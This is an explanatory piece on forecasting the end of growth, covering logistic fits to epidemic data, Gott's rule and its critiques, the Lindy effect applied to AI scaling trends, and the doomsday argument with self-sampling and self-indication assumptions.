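Using data up to 29 March, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. The peak does not prove the forecast wrong, because the measures had changed and events with a 26% chance often happen. The slowdown by 29 March was compatible with outcomes ranging from cases levelling off to continued exponential growth.

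Better records would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues generated error-free case counts from their model, with parameter values for which confinement fails to stop the growth, then fitted the model to the growing phase alone. The predictions still varied widely, and the fit gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding data did not always narrow the range. Some of this variation may come from the fitting method, which allowed for errors that these counts did not contain. Even with real data up to three weeks after the Spanish peak, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

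Forecasts of an epidemic's final size usually improve around the inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, whose second phase had its inflection point on 24 May. A fit to data up to 25 May gave a final total of 223 cases, with an uncertainty range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249. The errors were about 10% almost as soon as the inflection point had passed. But forecasters could not have known at the time that it had passed, because the method detected the outbreak's turning points only five to ten days after they happened.

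*On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) similarly found that logistic forecasts for COVID-19 in Chinese provinces became reliable only when an outbreak was at or near a mature stage. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Zika outbreaks in Brazil settled once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Knowledge from outside the case counts could improve earlier estimates. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, the estimate of the final size improved as that date approached the real one.

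Forecasters have sometimes predicted a turning point correctly. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* gives a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that infections in the city would reach their turning point on 13 April. They did, but the forecast gave only three days' notice.

Chance limits how well any fitting method can predict the final size of a small outbreak, even when the infection and recovery rates are known exactly. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are bound to die out because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. When that average is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean, because a few early patients who happen to infect several people can multiply the total.

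### When an early estimate is a lower bound

Because fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound. They cite a July 2020 forecast of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, in 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. New waves of infection caused much of that error, but the forecast was still correct as a lower bound.

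Whether the estimate is a minimum depends on how the proportional growth rate falls. If it falls steeply at first and more gently later, a logistic fit puts the ceiling too low. The fit puts the ceiling too high if the rate hardly falls at first and then drops sharply, as on the kinked curve. A sudden lockdown during an epidemic can cause the same overestimate.

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, took Chinese regions where the first outbreak had already ended and fitted the data as they would have looked on each earlier day. With about ten days of data, the estimated ceiling was usually 10 to 50 times the true final number of cases. It then approached the true value within another 10 to 20 days. A likely reason for the early overestimates is that strict controls stopped the spread abruptly, and the earliest counts could not yet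 show this. Their choice of curve may also have contributed. They call it logistic, but its inflection point always comes below half the ceiling, which favours higher estimates.

Other early estimates may not be bounds at all. Tátrai and Várallyay also published forecasts for most countries from data up to 27 March 2020. They forecast 999 cases for Eritrea, which had recorded six; 997 for El Salvador, which had recorded 13; and 990 for Greenland, which had recorded ten. They marked these forecasts as unreliable. Numbers so close to 1,000 in such different places probably came from a setting in the fitting program.

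An estimate of the ceiling is a reasonable lower bound on it when there is evidence that the damping begins early and increases gradually. If something could stop the growth suddenly, the ceiling may be far below the estimate. The level already reached is the only lower bound that doesn't need such evidence.

### Rules of thumb

Tátrai and Várallyay proposed trusting a fit once the estimated ceiling is less than three times the present level. In the Chinese regions, estimates between two and three times the present level were too high by a factor of no more than two, and those below twice the present level had only moderate errors. But the rule relies on the fitted ceiling, which may be wrong. A fit that puts the ceiling much too close to the present level will pass because of that error.

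Tátrai and Várallyay's own forecasts show this happening. For the United States, they estimated a ceiling of 272,177 cases, 2.7 times the count at the time, so by their rule any error should have been an overestimate. The country had recorded more than a million cases by the end of April. For Brazil, they estimated 5,288, only 1.55 times the count, which should have meant a moderate error, but the country went on to record tens of millions of cases. They had assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same, but both changed, and the rule gave no sign that they would.

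Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting the rule only if the ceiling were known from independent evidence. In that case, the observer already knows how many doublings remain, and the fit can help estimate only how long they will take.

Modis recommends fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives most weight to recent data. This counteracts the bias towards low ceilings, though not always by enough. He took this precaution when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast was 18% too low, which was within the margin he expected.

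The rule is much riskier early on, when a tiny error in one reading can multiply the calculated ceiling. Keeping the highest result may then mean choosing the fit most distorted by error. The rule would also have worsened the early overestimates for the Chinese regions. Modis says that forecasters must apply it within reason, which leaves much of the forecast to their judgement.

Averaging several types of curve, as Meade and Islam did, has better support from tests and depends less on any one form. In their review, they also recommend checking a model by its short-term forecasts, which a forecaster can do by holding back the latest few readings. This can expose a curve whose forecasts are already wrong, but it helps little early in growth, when curves with very different ceilings predict almost the same next few readings.

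## Predicting how long growth will last from how long it has lasted

When early readings fit curves with very different ceilings, a forecaster can instead estimate how much longer the growth will last using only how long it has already lasted. This method needs no equation for the growth, and people have applied it to walls, plays and governments as well as to trends. Predicting the level the growth will reach takes further assumptions.

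### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the method in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's total duration. Its future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that half, and a third as long at the end. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

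In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in *Nature*, Gott (1993) gave a general rule for predicting how long something will last from how long it has lasted. He extended the Copernican principle, which astronomers use to assume that an observer's location is not special, to the moment at which the observer looks.

Let t be the present age of something and T its total duration. At a random moment, t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that t is at most XT is simply X. But if t is at most XT, the remaining time is at least (1/X − 1)t. Writing Y for 1/X − 1 gives Gott's rule:

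P(remaining time ≥ Yt) = 1/(1 + Y)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one half, and the chance of lasting nine times as long again is one tenth. For a 95% forecast, Gott assumed that the present does not fall in the first or last fortieth of the total duration, which puts the remaining time between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, so he concluded that the species will probably last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. This is a version of what philosophers call the doomsday argument.

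Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his 95% limits on how much longer something will last. On the day his *Nature* article came out, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the limits were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. That success rate is very close to 95%, but the limits are wide. For a seven-year-old trend, they run from about two more months to 273 more years.

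### What changes when the observer knows the age

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, tried Gott's rule on cases with known answers. In one, a timer that always runs for 30 minutes has been running for 20. The rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will stop within the next ten minutes, but it is certain to stop in exactly ten. For a woman on her 50th birthday, the rule gives a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

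Caves (2008) explains that the rule is correct as long as the observer does not know the process's age. Suppose that every year one process begins that will last 10 years and another that will last 100. At any moment 110 are in progress, 10 short and 100 long. Half of each kind are in the first half of their lives, so 55 of the 110 will last at least as long again as they already have, which matches the rule. An observer who picks one at random, without learning its age, should give it a 50% chance of doing so.

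The rule holds for the collection as a whole but at few individual ages. A process aged three is certain to last another three years, whichever kind it is. One aged eight has a 50% chance of lasting another eight, because only the long kind lasts that long. One aged 20 must be the long kind, so it is certain to last another 20, and one aged 60 has no chance of lasting another 60.

In general, an observer has a prior, a probability for each possible duration before learning the age. Discovering that something has reached age t rules out all durations shorter than t and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. If S(t) is the prior probability of lasting at least t, then for something of known age t

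P(remaining time ≥ Yt) = S((1 + Y)t)/S(t)

This formula does not depend on the process being observed at a random moment. A short process is more likely than a long one to be young when somebody happens to see it, and Gott relied on this in a later derivation, which multiplies a prior proportional to 1/T by another factor of 1/T. Caves answers that a random visitor is also more likely to find a long process in progress, in proportion to its length, and that the two effects cancel. In the example, a process in progress is ten times as likely to be long as short. But one in ten of the short processes in progress is in its fourth year, against one in a hundred of the long ones, so learning that a process is in its fourth year brings the odds back to even, as they were when it began.

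The formula gives Gott's rule at every age only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T, which requires a prior proportional to 1/T². This prior contains no time scale, meaning no typical length of time such as a human lifespan. Under this prior, something that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to last ten more minutes as something that has lasted ten years is to last ten more years. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best available forecast only when the observer can't identify any time scale.

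Monton and Kierland (2006) defend Gott against part of this criticism in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two erupting, one that started minutes ago and one that started years ago. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on longer. They argue that the visitor may apply the scale-free assumption to geysers now erupting instead of to all geysers that ever erupt. A prior of 1/T for processes in progress then gives Gott's rule. Caves shows that this is equivalent to a prior of 1/T² for new processes, so the two sides disagree about how often the assumption is reasonable, not about the mathematics.

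Monton and Kierland concede that it is rarely reasonable to predict how long something will last from its age alone, because people usually know of some upper limit. They defend the weaker claim that a greater age is often a sign of a longer future. How much longer depends on the prior, and adult humans are an exception because they can expect fewer remaining years as they age.

### The bet on six old dogs

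In late 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered Gott a bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old. Gott would win $2,000 if the dog reached twice its age and lose $1,000 if it did not. By his own rule, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 overall and had only an 11% chance of losing money. He declined, and Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes his reason: "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by June 2008, and none had doubled its age.

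Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 dogs together, but not to a subset of the oldest or youngest, which are "special by definition". He expected the 95% limits to hold for at least 22 of the 24.

He is right about the 24 dogs, and Caves agrees. But his reply excludes the use that made the rule interesting. An owner who wants to know how long a dog will live usually knows how old it is, and a 12-year-old dog has the same prospects whether somebody picked it for its age or at random. Similarly, anyone forecasting a growth trend has some idea of when it started.

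In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) explains why Gott's tests succeed anyway. Suppose someone estimates each person's remaining life once in every year they live, always giving their current age as the answer. Half of these estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. They will also be very inaccurate, far too short for children and far too long for the old. Gott's results for plays and politicians therefore show that his article was published on an ordinary day for them, not that the rule is a good guide to a play or politician whose age we know.

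The rule assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, and even this assumption can fail. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. Growth may pose a similar problem, since people tend to ask how long it will last once it has become conspicuous.

### When the risk of ending is constant but unknown

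Ord gives a reason to expect older things to last longer without assuming that we observe them at a random moment. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers told at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate is a known constant k, the probability of lasting until time t is e^(−kt), and age doesn't help predict how much longer the thing will last. For example, an old atom of a known radioactive isotope is as likely to decay in the next hour as a new one.

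Now suppose that the rate is constant but the observer does not know its value, and considers every value from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. The probability of survival is then the average of all those curves:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Doubling the time then halves the probability, so the chance of lasting as long again is about one half, as in Gott's rule. The chance is already about 52% when Kt is 3.

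Each year that the thing survives is evidence against the higher hazard rates, so the observer's estimate of the risk falls even though the actual risk does not. Ord compares this with a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace solved two centuries ago. Someone draws balls from an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions, putting each back, and the first n are all white. If all proportions were equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). After seven white balls, that chance is one in nine, and the chance of drawing a black ball within the next two draws is 20%.

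The effect fades if the observer knows that the hazard rate exceeds some minimum. For example, if the rate is constant and known to be at least 10% a year, the chance of surviving seven more years is at most about one half, however long the thing has lasted. The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, as it does for people later in life. A slower rise only weakens the effect. If the hazard grows in proportion to age but the observer doesn't know how steeply, the survival curve eventually falls as 1/t², and the chance of lasting as long again is about one quarter.

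### The mean and the median

Writers on the Lindy effect often say that something's remaining lifetime will, on average, equal its present age. Mandelbrot's version was about the mean remaining lifetime, which equals the present age at every age only if the probability of surviving to age t falls as 1/t². Gott's rule is about the median remaining lifetime, which the thing has an even chance of exceeding. The median equals the present age when the survival probability falls as 1/t. Ord points out that the two versions are incompatible. The table applies three of Ord's survival curves to something seven years old.

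| Survival falls as | A process that produces this | Median time left | Mean time left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | Robustness drifts up and down at random, and the thing ends when it falls too low | 21 years | Infinite | 12% |
| 1/t | The hazard is constant but unknown | 7 years | Infinite | 22% |
| 1/t² | The hazard rises in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |

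The mean can be infinite even though every duration is finite. On the 1/t curve, something seven years old has a 10% chance of reaching 70 years, a 1% chance of reaching 700 and a 0.1% chance of reaching 7,000. Because the chance falls tenfold each time the duration rises tenfold, every tenfold range of durations adds the same amount to the mean, about 16 years, and the total grows without limit. The mean therefore depends entirely on extremely long durations for which there is no evidence, a problem the median does not have.

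### Alexander's forecast for AI

In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He wrote that most people date the current era of scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Someone who ignored everything else about AI might then expect the trend to continue for "on average, another seven years". He put the chance that it would end within two years at 22%.

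The 22% follows from Gott's rule. Something seven years old has a 7/9 chance of reaching nine, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. On the same curve, the median further lifetime is seven years and the mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, we need the 1/t² curve, which gives a 40% chance of ending within two years.

Alexander argues that people who answer forecasts of AI progress with the slogan about exponentials should either offer a model of what drives that progress or, if they treat it as a black box, accept the Lindy effect as their default. This is a fair challenge to someone who confidently expects the trend to end within a year, since the chance of that is 12.5% under Gott's rule. But the chance of ten more years is only 41% under the same rule, so it gives little support to confidence in a long continuation either.

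### Time left is not distance left

Converting Alexander's seven years into an amount of remaining growth requires assuming a growth rate. In 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of AI systems, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, seven years is about 23 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about ten million. Gott's rule provides no evidence for that figure, because the rule concerns only how long the trend will last, while the figure also assumes a constant pace.

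The yeast culture shows that a good forecast of how long growth will last doesn't guarantee a good forecast of how much growth remains. After eight hours, the yeast had doubled slightly more than five times. Gott's rule would have given a median forecast of eight more hours, close to the ten the yeast took to reach its final amount. But anyone who expected the same number of doublings again in that time would have forecast about 19 times the final amount, because less than one doubling remained.

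For computer chips, the rule's median estimate was too short. In 1965 the number of components on a chip had been doubling for about six years, so the median estimate was six more. The number was still doubling 40 years later, which had a 13% chance under the rule.

Applying the same reasoning to the level instead of the time gives a very different forecast. Ord notes that a version of the Lindy effect can apply to quantities such as the number of people who have bought an album. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever buy it, the median forecast is that as many people will buy it after you as before, so the total will double once more. If the total doubles every 3.6 months, that leaves 3.6 months of growth, compared with seven years in the forecast based on time. Both forecasts are meant to avoid assuming anything about scale, but they differ because the one based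 on time assumes you arrive at a random moment, while the one based on level assumes you arrive at a random point in the final total.

Ord's result about rising hazards leads to the same short forecast. Suppose growth is exponential and uses up something limited, so that the risk of its ending is proportional to the level reached and therefore also rises exponentially. If the observer doesn't know the scale of this risk, the median time left settles at one doubling time and does not increase with age.

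AI's record counts against assuming that each doubling has an even chance of being the last. METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which makes about ten doublings. Under that assumption, the chance of getting that far would have been about one in a thousand. People may be asking about AI because it has grown for so long, which weakens this evidence, but it is still unlikely that the trend had a 50% risk of ending at each doubling.

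A trend can also end before growth reaches its ceiling. Alexander's forecast is about when the trend will change shape. On a logistic curve, an observer might well say the exponential trend is over once the proportional growth rate has fallen by a tenth, when more than three doublings are still to come. If a successor technique takes over, there may be many more.

### When did the growth begin?

Gott's rule multiplies the present age, so any error in the starting date carries over into the forecast. Alexander considers both 2017 and 2019 as starting dates. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a companion essay from the same month, uses the rule to estimate when an advance as important as the last one will arrive. The median is nine more years if the count starts from the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and sixteen if it starts from the beginning of modern deep learning,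 which the essay puts in 2010.

Using these dates as the start of the whole AI trend changes the forecast a great deal. The chance of the trend ending within two years falls from 22% to 18% if it began in 2017 and to 11% if it began in 2010. The median remaining time is nine years for the 2017 start, which at the present pace is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. For the 2010 start it is sixteen years, or 53 doublings. The same essay dates the first neural networks to the 1950s. Starting there gives a median of about 70 years and well over 200 doublings, which no measure of ability could plausibly sustain.

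There is also a case for a later start date, because the present pace has not lasted seven years. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over the period METR first measured, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the faster growth counts as a new trend that began two years ago, the median forecast is that it will last two more years. That is between six and seven doublings at the present pace, a factor of about 100. A forecaster who combines the seven-year age of the whole trend with the present pace gets a factor of about ten million instead.

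The rule doesn't specify the right starting date, which depends on what the forecaster expects to end. A forecast of when language models will stop improving could reasonably start in 2017, while a forecast of when the latest doubling time will lengthen should start when that doubling time began. Choosing a date therefore requires the kind of knowledge about AI that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

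### Does AI growth lack a time scale?

Caves would apply the rule only when the observer can identify no relevant time scales. Even a little knowledge can make a forecast much narrower and more useful. Gott gives the example of Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days when the *Nature* article appeared. The rule put his remaining time in office between 3 and 4,953 days. A calculation based on the constitutional limit on terms, the chance of re-election and the fates of earlier presidents put it between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later, within both ranges.

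AI growth does have time scales, because building data centres takes time and money, and neither can grow forever. If spending on some input doubles every year and has reached a thousandth of the world's economic output, it cannot keep doubling for more than ten years unless output grows too. Alexander reports that forecasters who model these constraints expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years, but are less sure about what happens after that. He uses the Lindy effect only as a fallback for people who don't trust such models.

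Partial knowledge can fit between a full model and complete ignorance. Caves proposes a hazard rate of (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where T is here the age reached and τ is a time scale. With β at 0 this gives Gott's rule, and with β at 1 it gives a constant hazard of 1/τ. In between, age still counts in favour of survival, but less than Gott's rule implies. Applying it to a seven-year-old trend with a time scale of five years, chosen only as an illustration, gives these chances:

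| Weight given to the time scale | Ends within 2 years | Lasts at least 7 more | Lasts at least 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0, Gott's rule) | 22% | 50% | 26% |
| Some (β = 0.5) | 27% | 38% | 10% |
| Full (β = 1) | 33% | 25% | 2% |

The chance of an early end changes much less than the chance of a long continuation, so Alexander's two-year figure of 22% is easier to defend than his median of seven years, and both are easier to defend than any forecast for decades ahead. But the 22% also depends on the hazard changing gradually. If the growth is about to run out of something it needs, as the timer in Caves's example is about to run out of minutes, the forecaster can't tell from its age and has to look at what the growth depends on.

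## The doomsday argument and the choice of what you are a sample of

Gott's rule treats the present as a random moment in the life of a process. The doomsday argument, developed by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, instead treats you as a random person among all the people who will ever live. It concerns human extinction, but the same reasoning applies to anything whose members can be counted in order, such as the buyers of a product. In a growing process, someone who reasons as a random member will usually expect the end much sooner than someone who reasons as a visitor at a random moment.

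### The argument in numbers

Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. It starts from your birth rank, your place in the order in which all humans are born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 book chapter *The Doomsday Argument* puts the rank of people alive early this century at about 60 billion. Estimates vary, and 100 billion is a convenient round figure. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you consider the two equally likely before you think about your rank.

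If you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having this exact rank is one in 200 billion under the smaller total and one in 200 trillion under the larger. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of those chances:

odds on the smaller total = (0.5/0.5) × (1/200 billion)/(1/200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1

The probability of the smaller total rises from 50% to 99.9%. Any rank that both totals allow would give the same result.

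The answer still depends on the starting probability. Bostrom's chapter starts with a 5% probability for the smaller total and ends with 98%. Someone who starts with one in a thousand ends at about even odds. So Leslie claimed only that people should raise their estimate of the risk, whatever it was, and he hoped they would work to reduce it. The version with two totals is also a simplification. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes it as an extreme case of what Carter had in mind.

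This reasoning is uncontroversial when applied to balls in an urn. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) imagines two urns, one with balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other with balls numbered 1 to a million. You draw a ball from one urn without knowing which urn it is, and the ball is number 7. The probability that you drew from the ten-ball urn is 99.999%.

To show that birth ranks work in the same way, he borrows Leslie's thought experiment about someone who has forgotten their rank. If this person learned that their rank was higher than the smaller total, they would know that the larger total was correct. Learning that it was lower must therefore favour the smaller total, because otherwise the evidence could move the probability in only one direction. This is a good argument for the direction of the shift, but it doesn't settle what the person should have believed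 before learning the rank, and much of the later dispute is about that.

### One serial number

This argument is closely related to the German tank problem in statistics, named after the Allies' use of serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N and the Allies are equally likely to capture any of them. If N is at least n, the chance of capturing tank number n is 1/N.

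A scale-free prior for the total gives every doubling of N the same probability in advance, so it is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying it by the 1/N chance of the capture gives 1/N², and adding up everything from xn upwards gives, for large n,

P(N ≥ xn) = 1/x

The median total is therefore 2n, and the total has a 5% chance of exceeding 20n. Ord points out that the same holds for the number of houses on a street if you know one random house's number. For a birth rank of 100 billion, the median is 200 billion humans in all, with a 5% chance of more than two trillion.

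The wartime statisticians had many serial numbers. With ten independent captures and the same prior, the median estimate is only 7% above the highest number seen. The doomsday argument has a single draw, your own birth rank. Your neighbours' birth ranks don't count as further independent draws, because your neighbours are all alive now, and independent draws would be spread across the whole of human history.

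### Members and moments

Suppose a population starts with one member, doubles every generation, and stops after the twentieth. The last generation has 524,288 of the 1,048,575 members who ever lived, just over half, and the last three generations together have about seven eighths. A randomly chosen member is therefore probably near the end, but a visitor who arrives in a randomly chosen generation has a 5% chance of arriving in the last one.

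Because the human population has grown so much, counting births gives our species a much shorter future than counting years. Gott counted years, which gives a median of another 200,000 years. If he had counted births, the median would have been another 100 billion births. In his chapter, Bostrom considers a population that levels off at 12 billion people who each live for 80 years, or 150 million births a year. At that rate, another 100 billion births would take about 670 years.

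Both forecasts are based on the same facts about humanity. The shorter one follows from treating yourself as a random human, which seems natural because you are human. Most members of a growing population live near its end, but that alone does not show that any particular member should expect the end soon.

### The shooting room

Leslie tested this with a thought experiment. One person enters a room and someone rolls two dice. On a double six, the organisers shoot everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise everyone in the room leaves safely, a new group nine times as large as all the earlier ones together enters, and the dice are rolled again. The first four groups therefore have 1, 9, 90 and 900 people. Whenever the double six comes, at least 90% of all the people who entered will die. Yet each person waiting for a roll has a one in 36 chance of dying, or about 3%.

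The two figures seem to describe the same person's risk. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets*, show that only the argument for one in 36 is valid with an ordinary probability distribution. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* traces the paradox to the infinite expected number of players. If the chance of a further round were below one in ten, that number would be finite and the conflict would disappear.

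The mistake is easier to see if the number of rounds is limited. Suppose the organisers stop after 200 rounds even if nobody has rolled a double six. In 99.6% of games somebody will have, and at least 90% of the players in those games die. In the other 0.4% everybody survives, and those games are so large that they contain most of the players, averaged over many games. So although at least 90% of the players in a typical game die, anyone who enters, in whatever round, still has a one in 36 chance of dying.

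The economist Robin Hanson concluded that the Shooting Room is a counterexample to the doomsday argument. Hanson (1996) reports in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* that Leslie accepted this but replied that we do not know our own risk as the players know theirs. Leslie thought the difference had to do with whether the future is already determined, which Hanson thought was a confusion.

Leslie's reply is fair on the narrower point, because people do not know the chance of human extinction nearly as precisely as the odds of a dice roll. But the example shows how knowledge of a process can override the count of its members. If a population doubles every generation and has a known 1% risk of ending suddenly in each, a generation that has just begun has a 99% chance of not being the last, even though the last generation will contain about half of everyone who ever lives.

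### Three ways to sample one S-curve

Most growth that people try to forecast levels off gradually. Suppose a logistic curve is followed from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, and let u = y/L be the share of the ceiling reached. The probability that an observer finds the curve above 90% of its ceiling depends on what the observer is a random draw from.

A visitor might arrive at a random moment. The time the curve spends on each small step du is du/(ku(1 − u)), because growth is slow near both ends. The growth rate k cancels, which leaves

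∫ du/(u(1 − u)) from 0.9 to 0.99, divided by the same integral from 0.01 to 0.99 = ln 11/(2 ln 99) = 26%

Alternatively, the observer might be a random unit of growth, such as a random buyer at the moment of buying. Every step of equal height then counts equally:

∫ du from 0.9 to 0.99, divided by the same integral from 0.01 to 0.99 = 0.09/0.98 = 9%

Or the observer might be a random member of the population present at each moment, as if drawn from a list with one entry for every person in every year. Crowded years then have more entries, so each moment counts in proportion to u:

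∫ du/(1 − u) from 0.9 to 0.99, divided by the same integral from 0.01 to 0.99 = ln 10/ln 99 = 50%

| What the observer is a random draw from | Below 10% of the ceiling | Above 90% of the ceiling | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| Units of growth | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| Members present at each moment | 2% | 50% | 90% |

All three observers could be looking at the same graph. If they know only the present level and start with a scale-free prior for the ceiling, the medians in the table become forecasts. The visitor and the buyer would put the ceiling at twice the present level, and the member present would put it only 11% higher than the present level. Neither estimate is based on measuring how growth is slowing.

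The results for moments and members also depend on where the record ends. Following the curve to 99.9% of the ceiling instead of 99% raises the chance of being above 90% of the ceiling from 26% to 41% for a random moment and from 50% to 67% for a random member present. For a random unit of growth, the chance rises only from 9% to 10%, because hardly any growth is left after 99%. A long plateau contains many moments and many members, so an observer who samples either has to assume something about how long the plateau will last.

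### Does your existence count as evidence?

The doomsday argument depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković state it as the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a particular set, called your observer reference class. The assumption is only a rule for choosing probabilities and doesn't imply that a physical lottery assigned people to their places in history.

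The main rival to self-sampling as a starting point is the self-indication assumption, though the two can be combined. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence for a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the physicist Ken Olum illustrates the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that your room is one of the first ten.

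With self-sampling alone, you think heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. You are certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but have only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so finding yourself there makes you 99% confident of heads. If you also accept self-indication, you start out 99% confident of tails, because a hundred times as many people would exist. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms then lowers that confidence to 50%.

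The same thing happens with birth ranks. Let P(N) be the probability of a total of N humans on ordinary evidence. Self-indication multiplies it by N, and the chance of having your particular rank multiplies it by 1/N:

P(N | your existence and rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

The doomsday shift disappears completely, although your rank still rules out any smaller total. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, first made this objection in 1992. Bostrom credits a 1994 paper by Kopf, Krtous and Page with proving that the two effects cancel exactly, and notes that Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the proof independently.

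Self-indication also removes most of the difference between sampling a random member and sampling a random moment on the logistic curve. For a given present level, a ceiling twice as high means twice as many members in the whole process. Self-indication weights each possible ceiling by that total, which multiplies the weight for a random member, 1/(1 − u), by 1/u. This gives 1/(u(1 − u)), the weight for a random moment, so the chance of being above 90% of the ceiling falls from 50% to 26%.

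### Olum's case and the presumptuous philosopher

To decide which treatment of the coin toss is right, Olum compares two experiments with real volunteers. In one, the experimenter draws ten or a thousand people at random from a large pool. Being chosen is then evidence for the thousand, and learning that your room is among the first ten brings the probability of each outcome back to 50%. In the other, the experimenter has promised in advance to include you in either case, so being chosen is not evidence for either number, and the doomsday reasoning is correct. Olum argues that creation resembles the random draw. The experimenter could promise a place to at most ten people, because only ten are included if the coin lands heads. Most of the thousand therefore could not reason from such a promise, whereas everyone God creates is in the same position.

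Olum also points to some strange consequences of the doomsday argument. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, then on this argument your low birth rank cuts the probability of an explosion to less than 1%. The result would be the same even if the star had already exploded but its light had not yet reached Earth. Olum takes this as a reason to reject the reasoning, and something does seem to have gone wrong.

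Self-indication has an implausible consequence too. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines physicists who consider two theories of the universe equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them they don't need it, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times as likely to be true. Bostrom finds this absurd. He adds that if we gave any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers, self-indication would make us certain that it does, though astronomical evidence ought to settle that question.

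Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally plausible beforehand. He suggests they might not be, because a theory should perhaps lose plausibility in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second case, in which the two universes are the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill them. An experiment favours the theory with fewer observers and has a one in a million chance of being misleading. The philosopher, who began at a trillion to one in favour of the other theory, still thinks it a million times more likely and is willing to bet that a repeat of the experiment would support it.

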